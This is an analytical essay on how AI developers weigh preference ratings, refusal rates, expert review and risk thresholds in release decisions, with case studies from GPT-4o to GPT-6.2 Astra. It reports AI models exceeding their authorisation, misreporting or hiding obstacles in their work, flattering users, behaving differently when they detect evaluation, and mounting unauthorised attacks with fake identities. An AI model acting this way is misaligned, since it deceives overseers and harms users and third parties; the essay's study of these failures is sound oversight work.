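Preference ratings rarely help with severe risks, since a model that wins 58% of its comparisons could be above or below a weapons threshold. They are more useful for harms such as coldness towards someone in distress, where refusing offers little protection. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic considers declining to engage with a user in crisis a failure in itself.

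### The 2024 expert council

Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed an early explicit rule for combining scores with expert opinion. Before testing, Anthropic set numerical "thresholds of concern" for each area of severe risk. It intended these to be conservative, so that a model would cross them before becoming dangerous enough to need the next level of protection.

If the model crossed a threshold, Anthropic planned to convene a council of its Responsible Scaling Officer (who oversees its safety policy), the leaders of the evaluations and outside subject experts. The council would decide whether the model needed more intensive tests or stronger protections. Sonnet crossed none of the thresholds, so Anthropic did not use this plan.

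This design saves the experts' time for models that might be dangerous, but the council can't correct the tests when they miss a dangerous model. If the tests flag 90% of dangerous models and the council recognises 90% of those it sees, together they catch only 81%. Lower thresholds would raise the first figure but also cause more false alarms. The 2024 document gives neither the thresholds nor the scores, so outsiders can't tell how close Sonnet came to the thresholds.

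### Who decides now

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for AI help with chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. Another threshold covers AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to the CB-2 and AI research thresholds since the previous report.

These reports are central to version 3 of the policy, from February 2026. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is to publish one every three to six months, setting out the threats, evidence, protections and its overall assessment. For big advances in capability, the policy also creates veto points for the chief executive, the chief science officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors.

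OpenAI separates ability from safeguards more formally. Its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, so it also needs safeguards during development. For each model, a Capabilities Report assesses whether it has reached either level, and a Safeguards Report assesses its safeguards.

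The Safety Advisory Group, a team of senior OpenAI staff, reviews both reports and can recommend deployment, more testing or stronger protection. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Expert findings therefore pass through at least one group of OpenAI staff before they reach the people who decide.

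In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had concluded that a document mostly written in December 2023 no longer fitted the systems it was building. The existing thresholds stayed in use in the meantime. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied them to GPT-6 Astra, the first model the company rated Critical.

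Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bases its cyber threshold on harm rather than capability. A model crosses it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that a model could therefore count as High under OpenAI's rules without crossing Google's threshold. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. It put off setting one, then dropped the category in version 3 of its policy, though it still runs the tests.

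### How a score counts towards a threshold

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new legal requirements, describes unusually clearly how test scores inform its judgment. OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the results with performance levels set in advance. A low score on some tests can rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score doesn't establish that the model has it. OpenAI then uses red teams, expert consultations and expensive outside evaluations before reaching what it calls a holistic judgment.

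It makes sense to treat high and low scores differently, because a model that can't answer questions about laboratory work is unlikely to guide someone through it, while a high score, like Beam's, doesn't mean that novices will benefit. OpenAI treats any single measurement of ability as a lower bound, since testers may not have brought out the model's full ability.

OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when the evidence left real doubt, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. This shifts the burden of proof, so a missing or inconclusive test leads to more protection instead of less.

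The baseline in the threshold also affects which results count. OpenAI's middle tier for chemical and biological weapons covers meaningful help to novices relative to the tools available in 2021. A trial whose control group uses a 2026 search engine measures uplift against a different baseline, since that search engine may include AI answers. The trial could show no uplift even if the model gave novices far more help than anything available in 2021.

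### Safety cases

A threshold determines when a developer needs more protection, but not whether that protection is enough. To judge that, OpenAI has begun moving towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" because new abilities are hard to predict and the arguments can't yet be as rigorous as those for an aircraft.

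OpenAI's first guidelines cover reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, but not internal or public deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model has to pass before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release.

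Anthropic's August report is already laid out much like a safety case. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the report's three subjects: misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. In the misalignment chapter, which is the most formal, Anthropic argues for eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company would probably catch most harmful behaviour in time.

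Laying out the claims shows how much the conclusion depends on each of them. If a conclusion needs five independent claims to be true, and each is 95% likely, the conclusion is only 77% likely. Backup safeguards, by contrast, strengthen the argument. If two independent safeguards each stop 90% of attacks, only 1% get past both. Anthropic's argument contains both kinds of step, so a reader has to work out which claims are essential and which are backups.

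The argument can also fail because a safeguard wasn't working as described. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. As a result, it retrospectively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". No refusal test or expert panel run before release could have revealed this kind of fault, since it lay in what happened afterwards.

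### What the law asks for

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice both require evidence but leave most of the method to the developer. The California act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a transparency report for each new frontier model. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

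The European code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories write a safety framework, and a report on each model they place in the highest-risk class. OpenAI says it must update a model's report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example after a serious incident. It says it will also consider an update every six months for its most capable models.

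The two sets of rules differ most on outside evaluators. California requires developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but doesn't require them to use any. The European code asks for independent evaluators, with exceptions for models that resemble ones already judged safe and for developers that can't find anyone qualified. In its framework, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside input.

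Neither text sets a maximum harmful response rate or a minimum number of experts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, observes that new laws increasingly treat these frameworks as a way to hold the companies accountable. In effect, the law makes developers publish their own rules but mostly lets them decide how strict those rules are.

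### One model under three rules

Three reasonable rules can lead to three different release decisions from the same results. Suppose a developer has tested a new model. Raters preferred it to its predecessor in 58% of comparisons. Its harmless response rate was 97% and its over-refusal rate was 0.3%. Five biologists studied a helpful-only version, and one judged that it had crossed the threshold for weapons.

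Under a **weighted score**, the developer scores every result from 0 to 100, averages the scores and releases any model with an average of at least 80. The model gets 58 for its win rate, 97 for harmless responses, 99.7 for acceptable requests answered and 80 for the share of experts who thought it was below the threshold. The average is 83.7, so the developer releases the model.

A developer can set the formula for a score in advance and anyone can check the sum, so managers under pressure to launch can't decide afterwards that an awkward result was unimportant. But a good result in one test can make up for a bad one in another. If a second biologist had sided with the first, the average would have fallen to 78.7 and the model would have failed. If people had also preferred the model's answers more often, raising its win rate from 58% to 64%, the average would have been 80.2 and the model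 would have passed despite a biologist's warning about weapons.

When a weighted score combines expert review with other measures, giving the experts more weight means the other results must be better to offset a poor expert assessment, but they can still offset it. Weighted scores make more sense for results of the same kind, such as refusal rates on several subjects, though even public safety indices built that way depend heavily on the weights.

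**A veto for every expert.** Under this rule, one biologist's objection is enough to stop the release. The best argument for it is that a catastrophe, unlike a delay, can't be reversed. The objector may also have noticed something the other four missed.

To see the rule's drawbacks, suppose each biologist has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model to be past the threshold, and only a 40% chance of recognising a dangerous one. If they judge independently, the chances of blocking a safe model and of releasing a dangerous one depend on how many objections it takes to block a release.

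| Objections needed to block | Safe models blocked | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 34% |
| 3 of 5 | 1% | 68% |

A simple majority would let through about two thirds of the dangerous models, which is a strong reason not to decide such questions by majority vote. But the veto blocks 41% of safe models, and would block 65% with ten biologists. Under the veto, a developer could get more releases approved by consulting fewer experts or choosing ones who seldom object.

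Anthropic accepts a similar trade-off in its biology classifiers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in a reply to critics, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that missing very few dangerous requests means wrongly blocking a significant number of harmless ones. Biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are. However, a mistaken veto does more harm than a mistaken block, because it keeps the whole model from every user instead of denying one user an answer.

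**Overall judgement.** Under this rule, the decision-makers look at the reasons behind the results. On the figures above, 33% of safe models and 26% of dangerous ones would draw exactly one objection from five reviewers, so the count barely helps tell them apart. The biologist's findings matter much more. An objection based on a general feeling about how fast models are improving adds little, but if the model solved a problem that the other four reviewers never gave it, the one objection should count for more than the four approvals.

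If the developer can't answer the objection, it can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, so it treats the model as dangerous and asks whether the safeguards are sufficient. The 97% harmless response rate isn't enough to show that they are, because it covers every subject in the policy. If biology made up 5% of the harmful requests and all the failures were in biology, the model would have helped with 60% of the harmful biology requests. The developer needs the harmless response rate for biology alone, plus tests against determined attackers. It might then release the model with a biology classifier and reserve a version without the classifier for vetted scientists.

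The over-refusal rate also matters here, though the win rate is still irrelevant. The over-refusal rate is 0.3%, so the model itself turns away very few legitimate users and there is some room for a stricter filter.

Overall judgement uses the evidence best but is the easiest rule to abuse, because people who want to launch can nearly always find a reason to discount one expert. Written commitments reduce this problem. OpenAI's governance framework requires the company to document why it accepts a risk and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. A developer could go further and give each expert a limited veto, so that one reasoned objection automatically leads to stronger safeguards or more tests, but not to a complete block. The developer would then still benefit from a lone expert's insight without blocking two in five safe models.

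### Tests that share a flaw

When several tests agree, decision-makers should gain less confidence from the agreement if the tests could all be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose each of two tests misses a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss it 4% of the time, and adding a third such test cuts that to 0.8%. Now suppose that for 15% of dangerous models, the same flaw defeats every test, and that the remaining errors are unrelated. Each test still misses 20%, but the two together miss about 15.3%. A third test barely lowers that, because adding tests with the same flaw can't bring the rate below 15%.

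Evaluation awareness could be such a flaw. If a model recognises both the refusal test and the experts' invented cases as tests, it may behave unusually well in both. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Using the wrong version of the model can have the same effect. If the five biologists had studied the public version, its trained refusals might have kept them from seeing what it could do. The same refusals would also have produced the high harmless response rate. The developer would seem to have one reassuring result about ability and another about safeguards, but both would reflect the safeguards.

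An extra test is therefore most useful when it could fail for a different reason than the tests already run. If a model has received a good refusal score from a grader model, a few days of red teaming by people who don't know what the prompts were would add much more than another thousand prompts scored by the same grader.

### Decisions that outsiders can't check

A threshold set in advance limits a developer only if someone can tell when the model has crossed it. OpenAI's governance framework refers to predetermined levels of performance but gives no figures for them, and neither did Anthropic's 2024 document. Readers learn that a number exists and that the company has compared its model with it.

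Mowshowitz's broader complaint about version 3 of Anthropic's policy is that Anthropic can change it at any time, and he sees nothing in it that is likely to bind the company in an important way. He advises readers to treat it as a plan of action, not a set of commitments. Everything then depends on whether they trust Anthropic, though he expects the policy and the risk reports to have some influence on what the company does.

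Amodei has defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. This is partly right, because tests go out of date quickly. A threshold based on a benchmark that every model now passes would either block every model or be meaningless. But a developer could keep that flexibility and still publish the threshold it will use for the next model, then explain any later change. Outsiders could then tell whether a change improved the test or lowered the standard.

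Published reports leave out other information that readers need. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, but no report met the other seven. In particular, none stated what result would have proved its conclusion wrong.

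Two of their examples show how such omissions can affect a decision. OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no increase in ability, but it had used an easier multiple-choice format. When the test's designers ran the harder version they recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts' scores on one test came from a harder version, but it shows the model's ability much better than a comparison with earlier models does.

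The three reports came out before the checklist and were among the most detailed available, so the audit isn't evidence that these companies were unusually secretive. The audit also left out uplift trials and red teaming. A developer can have good safety reasons to withhold test questions, but it is harder to see a safety reason for withholding which results would change its release decision.

### Outside reviews of the reasoning

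A developer can also check a release decision by asking outsiders to review the whole argument for it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done this several times for Anthropic, and its reviews show that a conclusion can be right even when the argument for it is weak.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view in October. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was correct to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, but they based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities, not on the safeguards or alignment training. They considered Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Based on examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

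How long a low risk rating lasts depends on the reason for it. If safeguards keep the risk low, a somewhat stronger model may be safe with the same safeguards. If the risk is low only because the model isn't capable enough to do much damage, the developer has to make that argument again for every new model, and at some point the argument will fail.

METR had made a related criticism of the previous report. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low in February. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These two findings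 are compatible, because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed while the risk is still low, but they raise the question of whether Anthropic would have noticed if its models had crossed the threshold.

The October review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so Anthropic may have had better evidence that it didn't write down. That would only partly excuse the report, because its purpose is to set out the evidence.

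Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. METR states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that no conclusion changed. The published review is critical, which gives that statement some support, but readers would never have seen a review that Anthropic had vetoed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt METR can be a real check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

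Evaluators' access is improving. Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. OpenAI has signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these evaluators can get training data, unreleased versions of models and conversations with the researchers responsible, depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI acknowledges that the agreements also support commitments it made under an accord with the White House. As reported, neither arrangement gives an evaluator the power to stop a release.

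### A common threshold

Even a developer with good rules may face pressure to relax them if its competitors have weaker ones. OpenAI's framework explicitly allows the company to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, find no meaningful increase in overall risk and stay more protective than the other company.

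Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold that all developers would share and outsiders could audit. For misuse, they would express it as expected harm:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The harm that counts against a model is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at some kind of cyberattack, 1% succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a model that anyone can use raises the success rate to 3%, it adds $200 million a year.

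Anterola and colleagues then multiply the added harm by a factor for how the developer releases the model. Public access through an API has a factor of 1. If restricting the model to vetted users had a factor of 0.1, the added harm would fall to $20 million. Releasing the weights could have a factor above 1, since anyone could then remove the safeguards.

Most kinds of evidence fit clearly into the formula. Expert review and uplift trials help estimate the chance of success. Refusal rates and red teaming help estimate how much the safeguards reduce that chance in practice. A win rate has no obvious place, except that a better-liked model may attract more users, including criminals.

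The numbers are hard to find. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a model increased that cost by 1%, the added harm could be anywhere from $1 billion to $10 billion a year, even before allowing for uncertainty about the 1%. This result is not directly comparable with California's $1 billion legal figure, which is for a single incident rather than a whole year. Anterola and colleagues describe their other inputs, including the release factors, as their own illustrative assumptions.

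For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too limited to support any number. One input to the formula is the chance that a novice succeeds with a model's help, and the results of the largest laboratory trial so far were consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to a considerable benefit. Until larger trials narrow that range, a shared biological threshold would have to rest on expert judgement, despite the disagreement among experts.

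## Release decisions on record

Developers do not yet share a threshold for release, so each weighs its evidence by its own rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have explained several decisions in enough detail to show which evidence they relied on.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

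The results before launch were mostly good. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts, showed no cause for alarm. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. None of the required tests measured sycophancy. Refusal rates were unlikely to reveal it either, since a model can refuse every malicious request and still praise an ordinary user's rash plan.

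The expert reviewers were OpenAI's own model designers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the cause, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these remarks alone. It launched the update because users who had tried it liked it, a decision it now calls wrong. The problem was clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days of exposure could affect many people.

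The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained this update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT and also uses such votes to judge A/B tests. If users tend to reward agreement, training on their votes makes a model more agreeable, and testing with their votes then makes the change look like an improvement. OpenAI believes that the training on votes, together with other changes, weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The designers' unease was separate evidence because it didn't come from those votes.

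OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committing to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to offer an early trial to users who want to give feedback, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* calls OpenAI's first explanation "paper thin", but the second is unusually frank about how the company made the decision.

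It is harder to say how OpenAI should have treated the designers' remarks at the time. If testers often feel that something is off about updates that turn out fine, blocking every such update would hold back many good ones, and OpenAI doesn't say how often this happens. But it could have delayed the launch by a few days to find out what bothered the designers and write a test for it.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

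Anthropic based its decision about Claude Opus 4 a month later on uncertainty about what the model could do. In the small weapons-planning trial described earlier, both Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 raised participants' scores, Opus 4 by more. Given this result and those from expert red teaming and question sets, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold either, and refusal tests and user preferences could not resolve the question.

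Under Anthropic's policy at the time, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Anthropic released Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which included classifiers aimed at weapons-related requests and tighter security for the model's weights. It released Sonnet 4 the same day with its ordinary protections.

A simple calculation shows why a developer might add protections without proof of danger. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model unprotected would be 1,000 times as costly as protecting a safe one unnecessarily. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, and the protections work, they are worthwhile whenever

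1,000 × *p* > 1 − *p*

or whenever *p* is above about 0.1%. The difficulty is that the same argument might justify stronger protections for Sonnet 4, which also raised scores in the trial. Anthropic drew a line between the two models on the basis of all its tests, but the trial alone was too small to support that line.

Anthropic went on to use the stronger protections for later models. The absence of a known attack involving Opus 4 doesn't show whether the protections were necessary. The model may never have been dangerous enough, the protections may have worked, or nobody capable may have tried. Outsiders also can't assume that the protections always worked as described, because a gap in Anthropic's classifiers later went unnoticed for eleven months.

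OpenAI used similar reasoning for GPT-6 Astra, and in that case further tests resolved the doubt. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. On September 1, after more evaluations, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the Critical level. If it had waited for proof, it would have lost several weeks of preparation.

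### Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026

One of the main questions for Claude Opus 4.6 was whether it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The model had saturated most of the company's automated tests for this. In one test, which involved making code run faster, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental setup. Anthropic had equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work. The company concluded that the tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached the automation threshold.

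The developer relied heavily on a survey of 16 of its staff to judge whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. None of them thought it could do so within three months, even with better tools. Their estimates of how much the model raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. The refusal rates and the honesty ratings from crowdworkers had no bearing on whether the model could replace a researcher.

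Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold and released it to the public. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, because it expected that crossing the threshold would become harder to rule out.

Sixteen people is a small sample. Even if 17% of the relevant staff had thought the model could replace a junior researcher, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time. The respondents also worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and some may have had a financial interest in its success.

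The most serious criticism concerns how Anthropic followed up on people's answers. In its system card for the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that fewer staff saw Opus 4.6 as a possible replacement after a "clarifying dialogue". This may have corrected real misunderstandings of the question. But if a company questions only the people whose answers would make a release harder, any change in the count will favor release. Anthropic could have avoided this problem by also questioning some of those who said no, or by having an outsider run the interviews.

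A survey was still reasonable. Researchers who use a model every day know whether it can handle a vague, week-long assignment, which a test with a clear score is unlikely to show. But Anthropic relied too heavily on one small survey. METR later judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

By April, the answers had begun to change. Of 18 staff surveyed about Mythos Preview, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so within three months if the tools around it improved. Anthropic suspected that another round of discussion would have lowered these numbers too, but didn't hold one this time.

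### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5, April to June 2026

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because, in tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Security professionals checked a sample of its findings, but their review mostly confirmed what the model had already demonstrated. User preferences and refusal rates did not determine the decision.

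In its most prominent decision to hold back a model, Anthropic gave access to only roughly 50 organisations, many of them responsible for widely used software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. No formal threshold required this restriction, which Anthropic said did not follow from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company had at first considered Mythos too dangerous to release. Fable 5 came with extra classifiers, which *Behold Mythos!* lists as covering cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, the building of cutting-edge AI, and distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Flagged requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and selected partners could use Mythos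 5.

Anthropic had found a way to offer most of the Mythos-class model's abilities while keeping the most dangerous ones from the general public. It hadn't found the class to be less dangerous than it thought in April, so the release depended on the classifiers, and a serious fault in them would have meant reconsidering it.

ForkLog's *Anthropic Unveils Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic set the classifiers conservatively so that it could release the model safely and quickly. Anthropic accepted more mistaken blocks in return for an earlier launch, and it warned that the precautions could inappropriately hinder the model. The mistaken blocks affected people whose legitimate work resembles an attack.

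Even a low blocking rate can mean many mistakes for each attack prevented. Suppose classifiers trigger in 5% of sessions, the upper limit of Anthropic's launch figure, and one session in 10,000 involves a real attack. Even if the classifiers catch every attack, they will interrupt 499 harmless sessions for each one. Many of those interruptions are tolerable because Opus 4.8 answers instead, but not for a security specialist who needs the stronger model to find a flaw before a criminal does. By November, Anthropic had substantially reduced the number of blocks with Fable 5.2.

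Anthropic soon lost sole control of the decision, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). The post says that the US government shut down Fable and Mythos in June, and that the model returned in July with the government involved. In September, Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had affirmed its ban on Mythos.

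Restricting access also does little to prevent harm that the model causes on its own initiative. Mythos 5 was available only to selected users when it tried to attack real people during a government test in July. Vetting can keep out malicious customers, but these testers had no malicious purpose.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September followed much the same pattern as Anthropic's releases. Semafor reports that OpenAI at first limited the model to businesses so they could address vulnerabilities. According to the blog post, OpenAI also withheld the most advanced cyber abilities from the public.

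### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan after internal safety tests. In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

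The company's statements in September give more detail about the evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it told users about its work. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than the previous one, including failing to disclose accurately what it had done.

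These alignment tests were the decisive evidence. A high level of dangerous ability alone can't have stopped the release, because OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level. Refusal rates wouldn't have revealed the problem, because a model can exceed its permissions while carrying out a harmless request. There is no sign that outside experts or user preferences played a significant part.

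Preference ratings might have favoured the new model. Jain said that it had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Users are likely to welcome that improvement, though they may object if they learn that the model went somewhere it wasn't allowed. OpenAI describes a trade-off between laziness and overstepping limits, and in this case it judged that the gain in persistence didn't justify the loss of control.

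OpenAI itself decided to scrap Astra 6.1. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) thinks the decision was probably right but objects to leaving such decisions to a private company. Competitors have strong incentives to take advantage of a delay, and some of OpenAI's users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

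Withholding GPT-6.1 did not address related faults in GPT-6 Astra, which stayed on the market. On the same day as the Wall Street Journal report, the UK AI Security Institute published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

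OpenAI said it would keep working with the same base model, and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on what it calls "blocker deception". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

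OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because of weaknesses in honest reporting, so it seems to have accepted some weakness of this kind in GPT-6.2. That could be reasonable if GPT-6.1 was much worse. But OpenAI compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't show how much it improved on GPT-6.1. Publishing GPT-6.1's scores alongside the others would show roughly where OpenAI set the threshold for release.

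### When the evidence conflicted

The table sets out what settled each decision and what stood against it.

| Decision | Main reason | Main consideration on the other side | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Users liked it | Some expert testers felt it was off | Released, then withdrawn |
| Claude Opus 4 | Danger could not be ruled out | Danger was not established | Released with stronger protections |
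| Claude Opus 4.6 | None of 16 staff thought it could soon replace a researcher | Automatic tests could no longer rule this out | Released |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Strong hacking ability | No formal threshold required a restriction | Restricted to selected organisations |
| Claude Fable 5 | New classifiers covered the main dangers | They also blocked harmless work | Released with blocks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment tests | It gave up less on hard tasks | Held back |

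In both the GPT-4o and Opus 4.6 decisions, the developer relied on the evidence that favoured release. OpenAI followed its user data even though its expert testers had urged caution. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave more weight to its staff's reassuring judgement than to quantitative evidence.

Two cases can't establish a general bias, especially as the other decisions in the table led to restrictions, extra protections or no release. The Opus 4.6 tests had also become too easy to show whether the model was over the threshold. Still, a developer could guard against such a bias by deciding in advance which kind of evidence will take priority if the two kinds conflict. If OpenAI had agreed before the A/B test that unexplained doubts from testers would mean a week's delay, it would have been less tempted by users' enthusiasm.

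Anthropic based its decision to restrict Mythos Preview on demonstrations of hacking, with experts in a supporting role. OpenAI based its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra on tests of how an agent behaves while carrying out a task. Neither decision rested on human feedback, refusal rates or expert review in the usual sense. Tests of agent behavior are likely to matter more as people give models more work without supervision. An agent can cause harm without anyone making a harmful request, and its final answer may look excellent to a rater who can't see how the agent reached it.

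Refusal tests can lead developers to change a product considerably, but none of the release decisions in the table depended on a refusal rate. One likely reason is that developers can often fix poor refusals before the final decision by training the model further, changing the system prompt or adding a classifier. OpenAI did this when the GPT-6.2 models became less resistant to jailbreaks, adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse.

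### The decisions outsiders don't see

These cases are not a random sample of release decisions. OpenAI had to explain the GPT-4o update because users had already noticed the problem. Most of the other cases show a developer being careful, which is how developers would like the public to see them. Companies have less reason to describe a release that went ahead over an expert's objection and caused no visible trouble.

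This kind of selection can badly distort what outsiders learn from the cases. Suppose a developer's testers have vague doubts about ten updates, the developer launches all ten, and one goes visibly wrong. If the developer writes only about that one, the testers will seem to outsiders to have been right every time, when the developer's records show they were right once in ten. Even that count may be too low, because some of the other nine updates may have done harm that nobody traced.

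Some kinds of harm are much easier to notice than others. Sycophancy became obvious within days because so many people were talking to the model, but investigators may never connect a crime with the model that helped someone plan it. Even when a developer knows about an incident, it may not promptly tell the people affected. Jackson points out that after OpenAI's agents accessed Australian government medical data, officials didn't hear about it for weeks.

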